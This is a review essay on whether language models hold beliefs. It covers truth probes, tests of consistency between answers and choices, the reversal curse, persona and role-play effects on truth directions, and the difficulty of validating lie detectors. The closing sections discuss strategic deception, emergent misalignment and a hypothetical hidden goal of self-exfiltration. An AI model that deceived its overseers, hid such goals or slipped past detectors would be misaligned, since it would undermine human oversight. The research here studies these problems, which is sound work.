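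In the Volvo case, Gemma may contain cues favouring Volvo and stronger cues favouring BMW, and the probe may give the Volvo cues more weight. If so, Gemma has no hidden verdict that Volvo makes the B58, only cues that would have produced that verdict if weighted differently. Those cues are not a belief, just as one juror's opinion does not become the view of a divided jury because it turns out to be right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) points to another possible cue, arguing that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

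The formula also shows why results from a single layer can mislead. A probe at layer 10 reads only one position and receives nothing from later layers. The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B ended around layer 14 on average, so a probe at layer 10 could miss much of what they contribute. Its failure therefore wouldn't show that the model lacks the information. Poulis and colleagues examined every layer, but only at the last token, and they accept that the model might encode truth in a distributed or nonlinear way that their probes can't detect.

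#### Is a truth direction the hidden code?

The code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist would have to give each proposition its own state, and no truth direction does this. "The Colosseum is in Italy" and "The Taj Mahal is in India" get the same kind of score on the same direction, so the score can't distinguish one belief from the other. At best, it indicates that the model accepts whatever statement the rest of the activation represents. In Fodor's terms, the score would show whether a sentence is in the belief box, but researchers would still have to find the sentences.

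The score also exists only while the model processes the statement, so, like Network A's truth direction, it doesn't provide separate standing beliefs. The tests on implanted facts are another reason for caution, because truth probes classified false claims from a system prompt as true even though the models readily gave up those claims when challenged.

Truth directions give some support to representationalists who don't require beliefs to be stored separately. A statement's content together with its position on a direction the model uses would be a reasonable candidate for an occurrent belief, and an experimenter can change that position for one statement at a time. The evidence that models contain such directions is good for simple facts, especially in the middle layers of larger models. The evidence that models use these directions as beliefs is much weaker, since most of it concerns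 whether the model answers "true" or "false". It would be much stronger if moving one statement along the direction also changed the inferences, advice and plans that depend on that statement, but no others.

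## Behavioural studies of whether answers and choices fit together

If a model believes something, the belief should affect its decisions as well as its answer to a direct question. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model, by asking it many related questions and checking whether its answers and choices are consistent with each other.

People's answers and choices don't fit together perfectly either. In an example from Smolin and Wilder, a model puts the chance of an event at 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. A person might do the same because they dislike gambling, or because 60% was only a rough guess. A fair test therefore has to allow some inconsistency. It also has to check whether the model's behaviour is predictable in the particular way that beliefs would make it, because, as Wilder points out in a blog post, a system can be perfectly predictable without having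 beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder designed a test along these lines. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains.

| Domain | Case | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient's age, medical history and other details | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease |
| Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles | What one player has seen of the game so far | Whether a certain other player is a werewolf |
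| Social science | A description of an experiment with two conditions | Whether the first condition will have the higher average result |

They used 16 separate prompts for each case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decision prompts specified how much risk was enough for a yes, in three equivalent ways. For example, they told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told it that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered it a bet that gained four points if the patient was sick and lost one otherwise. Someone who wanted the best average result would say yes to all three whenever the probability was above 20%.

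The hypothesis is that one number per case, *z*, predicts all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. For decision prompt *j*, their equation is

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), where *β*ⱼ > 0

Here *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ are the same for every case, and *z* is the same for every prompt. For example, if *α*ⱼ is 2.77 and *β*ⱼ is 2 (invented numbers), the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 0.2. It says yes 80% of the time when *z* is 1/3, and 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1. In the equation for the model's reported probability, the report varies randomly around *z*.

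Because *β*ⱼ must be positive, the relationship is monotonic, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, the test would be too easy to pass. A single number can encode any pattern of answers in its digits, and a flexible enough formula could decode them, but that number wouldn't be a degree of belief. We should also expect monotonicity from a believer with sensible aims, since someone who wants to screen sick patients shouldn't become less willing to screen as disease becomes more likely.

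To test the equation, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ordered two cases for which the model's real answers differed. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number made no noticeable difference. For the best models, an equation fitted on two domains also predicted decisions in the third.

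Weaker models showed framing effects, making different decisions on equivalent prompts. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to follow the matching instruction about probability. The strongest models largely lacked these effects. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't turn them into decisions as instructed. The main equation allows for this, because *α*ⱼ and *β*ⱼ can differ between prompts. A model could therefore score well while ignoring the thresholds it was given. High concordance shows that a model's choices follow a common ordering of the cases, but doesn't show that they are right given its beliefs.

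#### The branching test

Smolin and Wilder also examined whether a degree of belief belongs to the model's weights or to one conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers given after another, but answers given after the same piece usually predicted better.

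So the weights make a model's estimates similar across conversations, and the written reasoning then changes them. But the "half" is a share of the variation and doesn't measure how large the variation was. If a model's estimates for one patient ranged only from 10% to 14%, it would be odd to say that the model had different beliefs in different conversations.

These are judgments about new cases, so they are closer to occurrent than to standing beliefs. A model needs standing knowledge of what causes kidney disease to make them, but the test doesn't show whether any one piece of that knowledge counts as a belief. The test also wouldn't work directly for the Colosseum, because that is a single case about which a competent model has almost no doubt.

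### Gaps between what models say and what they do

Other studies have found mismatches. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis, which the models could decline to give. If the reported probability reflects all the information a model uses to diagnose, the diagnosis should provide no further information about whether the patient has the condition. For example, among patients given a 35% chance of heart disease, those the model diagnoses with it should be no more likely to have it than the rest.

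All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test. Adding the model's decision to its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one.

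A model can fail the first test even if a belief guides all its decisions. Suppose it gives one patient a 30% chance of heart disease and another a 40% chance, but reports 35% for both. It will be more likely to diagnose the second patient, who is also more likely to be ill, so the diagnosis carries information that the report lacks. In this case, the failure shows only that the report was imprecise. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by treating the report as one of several noisy measurements of *z*. When they repeated the test using *z*, the most capable models' violations were small, averaging below 5% on their measure. But they had estimated *z* partly from the decisions they were testing, which makes the test easier to pass.

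#### Bets and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps. They asked seven models for the probability of real future events, then showed them the odds on a prediction market and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 40% chance should bet on it if the market's odds imply 25%, even though the model's own estimate is below 50%. In every version of the experiment, each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and in many cases the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

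Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they didn't fail just because they couldn't do the arithmetic. But the prompt described the market as fair, and a model that took this to mean the odds were accurate would have had no reason to prefer either side.

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should be more willing to give up answers it is less confident in. On their scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfectly consistent, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions when they calculated confidence from token probabilities. It scored 0.64 on the same questions when they measured confidence by sampling several answers. The two measures can't both be good guides to how confident the model was. Pal and colleagues accept that how they measured confidence may explain part of the gap,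 but they also think models may have no fixed internal confidence to measure.

#### Choices and stated reasons

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' choices with their explanations. Each problem offered two options, such as two drugs, rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They fitted an equation to a model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute:

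log(P(A) / P(B)) = *b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄

where each *d* is option A's advantage on one attribute and each *w* is that attribute's weight. The equation predicted 80.4% of new choices. But when models named the attribute that had mattered most, it matched the one with the largest contribution in the equation only 61.0% of the time.

The 61.0% figure understates how well models explain their choices. The equation's attribute always supported the option that the equation predicted, so the attribute the model named was very unlikely to match it in the one-fifth of cases where the model chose the other option. A further analysis used the model's actual choice instead. When one attribute clearly contributed more than the others, the model named a different one only 11% of the time.

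Some of the mismatches seem to be real errors. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the equation and the model's explanation disagreed, and deleted one attribute from the descriptions. The model's choice changed in 59% of cases when they deleted the equation's attribute, and in 36% when they deleted the attribute the model had named.

#### Whether the studies conflict

These studies mostly measure different things. Freedman and Toni tested whether models can identify the reasons for their choices. A person can act on a belief without knowing that it was the deciding factor, so errors in identifying reasons are weak evidence against belief. Yamin and colleagues tested whether one report fully captures a belief, while Smolin and Wilder tested whether any single number could account for the answers. Pal and colleagues' results are the hardest to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's, but they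 come from older models, and Smolin and Wilder also found that less capable models were less coherent.

Studies disagree about how well models adjust their decisions to the stakes. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often give useful estimates of their own uncertainty but keep answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer is so high that they would do better to abstain. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models adjusted much better. Perhaps training gives models a strong tendency to answer, which doesn't show up when they choose between two answers. If so, a model could have a stable degree of belief and still fail to act on it in some situations.

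### Facts that models recall in one direction

A model can also answer one question about a fact correctly and fail another about the same fact. The best-known example is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it in *The Reversal Curse* by training GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. Models trained on sentences with the name first had the same problem in reverse. When given the description, they assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

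Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in what GPT-4 had learned about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The gap is smaller in later models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% when asked in reverse. The questions differed from Berglund and colleagues', so the figures don't measure progress exactly. Letting models reason before answering narrowed the gap. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine.

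Direction-dependent recall explains most of this. Subject enrichment at "Tom Cruise" can add his mother's name, but enrichment at "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" adds nothing about him unless the model has also learned to get from her name to his. A commenter on *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a LessWrong post about the research, imagines a neuron that responds to "Tom Cruise" and makes the model more likely to output "Mary". That neuron would not help a model that started from the mother's name.

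A multiple-choice question avoids the problem by including "Tom Cruise" among the options, so the model can start from his name and check whether the mother's name fits. Reasoning may help similarly if the model names possible sons and checks each one. Models can also easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, because both names are then available to attention heads.

On multiple-choice tests, recent models, like people, can often recognise a reversed fact that they can't recall, which makes it harder to dismiss their knowledge as mere association between words. However, success in both directions doesn't show that a single state produces both answers. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) points out that when developers overcome the curse by adding reversed sentences to the training data, the model still stores the two directions separately.

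### Fragmentation

Philosophers had discussed similar problems in people long before language models. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He attributed this inconsistency to his beliefs having been divided into fragments, each consistent, which guided him on different occasions. Robert Stalnaker used the same idea in 1984 to explain how people can fail to see what follows from their beliefs. If the premises are in separate fragments, a person may never put them together.

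*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) develops the idea with an example close to the reversal curse. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say he believes that the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden, we seem to predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, that he can answer neither.

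Elga and Rayo therefore describe Jack with an access table, which lists the information available to him in each kind of situation where he might need it, or "elicitation condition". A phone book and a reverse phone book contain the same listings, but only the second lets a reader find a name quickly from a number. We can make a similar table for GPT-4 as Berglund and colleagues tested it.

| Elicitation condition | Information available to GPT-4 |
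|---|---|
| Someone asks who Tom Cruise's mother is | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother |
| Someone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is | Nothing relevant |
| Someone asks who her son is, and the prompt states that she is Tom Cruise's mother | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother |

In the last row, the information comes from the prompt, not the weights. That row shows that GPT-4's failure in the second row was not a failure to understand that a woman is her son's mother.

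#### Does fragmentation rescue belief?

An access table can describe any behaviour if each row is specific enough. If a model named Berlin or Hamburg as Germany's capital depending on the wording of the question, we could give each wording its own row, but then the table would only repeat the model's answers. To avoid this, Elga and Rayo want conditions narrow enough to account for as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to keep the description systematic.

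We can apply this to language models by checking whether a table based on some questions predicts the answers to others. The table for the reversal curse does this well, because its rows concern the direction of a question and the same difference between directions appears for many celebrities and many models. If the explanation in terms of recall is right, the table should also predict which changes will help, such as offering a list of names. Here fragmentation explains the behaviour, and we can reasonably say that the model has the information but can't always access it. Unsystematic changes of answer after small changes of wording fail the test, so calling them fragmentation would not explain them.

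Fragmentation is also a better defence when information is missing from a row than when two rows conflict. Jack's rows don't conflict, because he never says that someone else lives in 23-H. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity used the law in calculations but rejected it when criticising a text, so its table would contain contradictory entries. People can be in this position too, as Lewis's beliefs about Princeton show. But if we treated the model as fragmented, we would have to say that it believes one law when calculating and another when criticising a text, and there might be no fact about which it believes overall.

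The table also affects how we should judge a false answer. A model that names the wrong son for Mary Lee Pfeiffer because it can't retrieve the right one isn't lying, even though it could have given the correct information if asked a different question.

### Coherent behaviour and the mechanism behind it

These results support interpretationism most. Smolin and Wilder's equation is a simple interpretation of a model as having a degree of belief and a set of decision thresholds, and it predicts capable models' choices in new situations. For judgments like these, an interpretationist has good reason to say that the models have beliefs. Dispositionalists can accept the results as evidence of several of the dispositions that make up belief, but they would also want to know whether the model draws further consequences from its view and keeps that view over time. A model that can answer a question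 in only one direction is an in-between believer on their account.

Representationalists learn less, because researchers calculate *z* from a model's answers, and it may not correspond to anything inside the model. Suppose a patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes influence all 16 of a model's answers about kidney disease, including whether to screen, and their relative weights are the same for every answer. A single weighted sum of these factors would then predict all 16 answers. One model might calculate this sum once and use it for every answer. Another might calculate it separately for each prompt, using different components each time, much as models add up several contributions to arrive at "Italy". Both would get the same concordance score, but only the first would have a common internal state that guides all its answers.

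Elga and Rayo deliberately leave the mechanism open so that an access table could describe creatures with completely different brains. Schwarz, another philosopher, calls it a crude simplification to think of information as stored in separate fragments of a mind. In language models, researchers could look for the mechanism directly by changing an activation that seems to carry the estimate of a patient's risk, then checking whether the reported probability, the screening decision and the bets all shift together.

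## Role-play studies of whose belief is being measured

Smolin and Wilder's branching test suggested that a model's estimates depend partly on its weights and partly on what it has already written in the conversation. Role-play is a more extreme case. The same weights can produce a doctor in one conversation and a flat-earther in another, and the two would disagree about a great deal. Anyone who says a language model believes something therefore has to say who or what the believer is. The main candidates are the weights, a single conversation, and a character the model plays.

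When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, whether it is lying depends on who counts as the believer. It is lying if the believer is the model, which normally says the Earth is round, but not if the believer is the character.

### Weights, conversations and characters

Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that he rules out the model itself because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character. He also rules out the hardware, because one machine can handle many conversations at once and a single conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas.

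Chalmers prefers the thread. In the definition that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a thread is a series of running instances, each of which receives the conversation's history from the one before. A thread can therefore survive a switch to a different model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin think a second mind takes over at that point, because the new model must reprocess the whole transcript with different weights, which replaces every internal state at once. They seem to be right at least about standing beliefs. After a switch, what the thread "knows" about the Colosseum would come from the new weights, so it could change without any new evidence.

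Goldstein and Lederman, whose 2025 paper Beckmann and Butlin summarise, start from interpretationism, so they look for something whose behaviour can be predicted well from a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires. A model as a whole fails this test because its behaviour varies too much. A model running in one conversation does better, since it usually tries to be helpful, honest and harmless while pursuing the goals in its prompt.

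The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that hardly anything except the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads also carry internal states forward. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 100 earlier positions through 8 sets of stored vectors in each of 80 layers, a total of 64,000 connections. Some connections of this kind carry plans. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began.

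#### Characters as believers

Beckmann and Butlin add the character as a serious candidate for whose beliefs are being measured. They define a persona as a stable, recurring set of dispositions that people can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. Examples include the helpful assistant and the malicious persona that appears in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.

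Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways in which a persona could be a mind. It might exist only within one conversation, so that a drastic change of persona would replace one mind with another. Or it might be the set of mechanisms in a model that produces the persona, and the same mind would then take part in every conversation where the persona appears. That mind could believe contradictory things at once if two users told it different stories about recent events. They compare this to a person believing different things at different times, because in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs.

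One of their small experiments tested how a persona lasts through a conversation. They gave Qwen3-32B a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious, then edited the activations it had stored for its own earlier replies, moving them towards the ordinary assistant persona. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials without the edit, and a language model in all ten trials with it. The transcript was the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine on its own which character speaks.

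The main alternative to treating the character as the believer is to treat the conversation as the believer. On this view, a change of persona doesn't create a new believer, just as a man whose personality changes after a brain injury is still the same man, because the new persona has access to everything the old one stored during the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether the believer is the character or the conversation.

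Congdon doubts that any of this involves belief. He argues that if one instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, they are context-dependent predictions rather than psychological states. This is a good objection if the instruction reverses everything that a belief normally affects. If it reverses only the model's answers, the model may have kept its beliefs while playing the role, so researchers need to examine more than those answers.

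### Truth directions that invert during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such changes in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and made "yes" the right answer to half of them. They gave the model each question with each possible answer, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell right answers from wrong ones.

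Lampinen and colleagues' first probe began to classify wrong answers as factual after a user announced that it was "opposite day" and a few reversed answers followed. The probe may have been detecting the answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, still labelling answers by whether they were actually true, and used the resulting direction in their main experiments.

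They summarise the probe's scores for a set of questions as a margin:

margin = sum over questions of [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1, the question subtracts 2 instead. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the wrong answers above the right ones on the whole.

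Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma two conversations it had not produced, with the replies presented as its own. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions in both conversations, but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way.

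| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras result is the more informative of the two. Gemma should have got about half the balanced questions right if the conversation had merely confused it, but it got all of them wrong. The consciousness questions are also a poor test of factuality, because whether a model has experiences is in dispute.

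The inversion also appeared when Lampinen and colleagues had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could. They think the similarity supports a role-play explanation, since the change occurs whether Gemma writes the replies or only reads them. But this is weak evidence, because a transformer computes essentially the same activations from a given text regardless of who wrote it. We would expect similar results even if the conversation had changed Gemma's beliefs.

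Two other experiments are more helpful. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the side that was speaking. When the model had apparently written a science fiction story at the user's request, the representations changed much less than in the conversations. It seems to matter that the model has been speaking as someone who accepts the claim, because the claim's presence in the prompt is not enough to invert the representations.

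### "Default belief" and characters who deny facts

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question of who the believer is by choosing the model's ordinary assistant character. They define a model's default belief as what this character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They asked the assistant each question five times and discarded questions on which it disagreed with the facts. Any answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if the character giving the answer would accept it as true.

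They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false statement can harm a user whether or not the model was playing a character. That is a sensible reason to want a detector for such statements, but it doesn't show that the assistant's beliefs are the model's own, since the assistant is also a character that developers trained the model to play. The researchers also kept only questions that the assistant got right, so their data can't show whether a probe detects default belief or well-known facts. Testing the probe on questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate the two.

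The test used 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A one-line prompt introduced each character without specifying its answers. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses.

A probe could do well on these responses just by recognising the character's prompt, since every false answer followed one. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed the assistant's true answer after the character's prompt, as if the character had given it. The table shows how often some of the probes ranked a true answer above a false one in Llama 3.3 70B (0.5 is chance).

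| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements of fact | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| The same facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
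| Von Klinski and colleagues' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Three of the older probes did worse than chance when both answers followed the character's prompt. Further tests suggested that some probes were responding to whether an answer was likely or obeyed instructions. The new probe was trained on facts stated in a chat and on questions where the prompt required the wrong answer. Its training labels followed the facts, so it couldn't succeed by scoring obedient answers higher.

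This remedy is much the same as Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training, but the results differ. In Gemma 3 27B, which they also used, the new probe still scored 0.900 with both answers after the character's prompt. It did worse on fictional worlds, scoring only 0.693 for a wizard from *Harry Potter*. The study covered only single questions after a short prompt, so it doesn't show whether the new probe would still work in a long conversation about chakras.

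### Playing a character and adopting its views

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined a truth probe with tests of behaviour. The characters were 10 historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each one, they compared false claims the character would have accepted with false claims on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether.

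Prompts easily made Llama 3.3 70B speak as these characters but barely changed how it represented the claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained the model in three ways. They scaled the probe scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, which makes a rise of 0.05 a twentieth of the gap. To test commitment, they had the model assert a claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

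| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Defended the claim | Used it in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer training on the character's outlook and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows are directly comparable. Both kinds of training produced a convincing character, but only the longer training made the model stand by the character's false beliefs most of the time. After the shorter training, the model often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character. The last row can't be compared directly with these two because it concerns different claims, and its probe score covers only those that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

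Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in a user message rather than in the model's reply. This could have hidden a change, because Beckmann and Butlin found that an internal measure of Qwen3-32B's own persona seemed to track the user instead during user messages. However, placing the claims in the model's replies gave similar results.

### What an inverted truth direction could mean

The inversion in Gemma has at least three possible explanations. The conversation may have changed a belief, the probe may have tracked what the character would say, or the model may represent truth relative to a context.

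The conversation left the weights unchanged, so if the weights are the believer, it cannot have changed a standing belief. If the believer is instead the model within a single conversation, its view could have changed, as a person's might during a long discussion. But the scripted argument counts against that explanation, because a single believer wouldn't reverse its view with every message. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies. This partly restored the original representations, although the user had offered no evidence about chakras. A change of role explains this better than a change of mind, unless each character counts as a separate believer.

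The other two explanations are harder to tell apart. The opposite-day training taught the probe to ignore one kind of reversed answer, but the probe may still have followed a character's opinions about a particular topic. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the same conversations would help. If its scores stayed stable while the other probe's inverted, Gemma would still contain information about which answers were true. Researchers would then have to check whether Gemma used this information, for example when it left the role or when acting on the character's claim would cause harm.

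A character who lies would provide another test of whether a probe tracks what the character would say or what the character thinks is true. Von Klinski and colleagues' data include Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may say otherwise. If a long conversation established that such a character always gave the right answer in public, the first kind of probe should favour 42 and the second 13. Beckmann and Butlin favour the second kind of explanation for Gemma, in which the probe tracks truth as the character sees it. They compare this with a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. That direction responds weakly to writing a phishing email when the model is the assistant and strongly when it is a malicious persona.

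Sturgeon and colleagues offer some evidence against the idea that truth probes only track what a character would say. They trained a second probe to separate the false claims a character would accept from those it would reject, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). But perpendicular probes can give related scores if the properties they detect tend to occur together. The result is also limited to Llama, where prompts caused no inversion, so it doesn't establish what happened in Gemma.

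If the character's reasoning depends on the inverted state, a representationalist has most reason to favour context-relative truth, and the state would be an occurrent belief of the character or the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues didn't establish that the reasoning depends on this state, because they read the activations after supplying the answer. They also altered a different direction before the answer, and the effect after the chakras conversation was the opposite of the effect with no conversation, but this doesn't show what the original direction does.

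A dispositionalist cares less about the inversion than about what the model does afterward. A model that plays Darwin after a prompt or brief training, and drops its claim that the ether exists when someone objects, has few of the dispositions of a believer. A model given the longer character training has many more, so it is at least an in-between believer. Nobody has tested the chakras conversation thoroughly enough to tell how close the model in it comes to believing.

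Interpretationists can often treat the model as an actor with a single set of beliefs. This works well for opposite day and the scripted argument. It works less well when a conversation drifts into strange claims without anyone asking the model to play a role. They may then predict the next reply better by assuming that the character believes those claims than by assuming that an actor with ordinary beliefs is performing.

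## Tests of lie detectors and the problem of proving belief

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know to be lies. If developers train a model to say the sky is green, its answer could be a lie, a sincere mistake or a conditioned reflex. A detector that does not flag the answer has failed only if the answer is a lie.

Cooney and colleagues add a condition to the usual definition of a lie. The model must know, in the same conversation, that its statement is false. Some earlier studies counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context. The difference matters for distributed knowledge because a model may have access to a fact when answering one question but not another.

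### Why clear examples are scarce

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Strategic deception here means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something, so researchers have to know what the model believes and wants before they can apply the label.

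Conditioning can look like deception. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may understand that its owner will think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another developer's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie to anyone who knows which model is running. But they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without convincing contrary evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. When they gave it more obviously fictional roles, such as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House,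 it nearly always returned to its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

Many tests label a reply as a lie if the model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to lie. This assumes the model keeps the same belief when the prompt changes, but the Gemini experiment shows that it may not.

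Smith and colleagues take a broadly interpretationist view of belief, which is harder to apply to chatbots than to animals. We can usually guess what an animal wants and then infer what it believes from what it does. With a chatbot, we are unsure what it wants, and nearly all it does is produce more statements. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in models that use tools, since their actions can contradict their words. Most recent studies test whether a model says things it knows are false, whatever its motive, but they still have to establish what the model believes.

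### Two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that it can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developers' control.

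A simple calculation shows how demanding the strong hope is. Suppose developers think it equally likely that a model has such a goal and knows it, or that it has no such goal. The model denies having the goal, and the detector raises no alarm. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest denials, then

P(lie | no alarm) = (1 − *t*) / [(1 − *t*) + (1 − *f*)]

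With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.08, the chance that the model is lying is still about 10%. The detector's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies it catches and the share of honest statements it passes, would be 0.91. Cooney and colleagues' best single-layer detector also scored 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested. Asking the model more questions would help only if the detector did not make the same mistake on all of them.

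The calculation also assumes that *t* is the same for the developers' model as for the models used to measure it. To measure *t*, researchers must build a model that lies and prove that it believes the opposite of what it says, but proving this is a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, which restricts the tests to models whose lies somebody can already detect in at least one setting, and these models may be easier to catch than others. The weak hope largely avoids the problem, because researchers only have to show that the model does something harmful that the detector helps them find.

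How serious the circularity is depends partly on the account of belief. Dispositionalism rules out beliefs that would not show in any setting, so every hidden belief is detectable in some setting. The remaining worry is the practical one that researchers may not have tried the right setting. A representationalist must also allow for a belief that affects the model's processing without producing any behaviour researchers would recognise as a sign of it.

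### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

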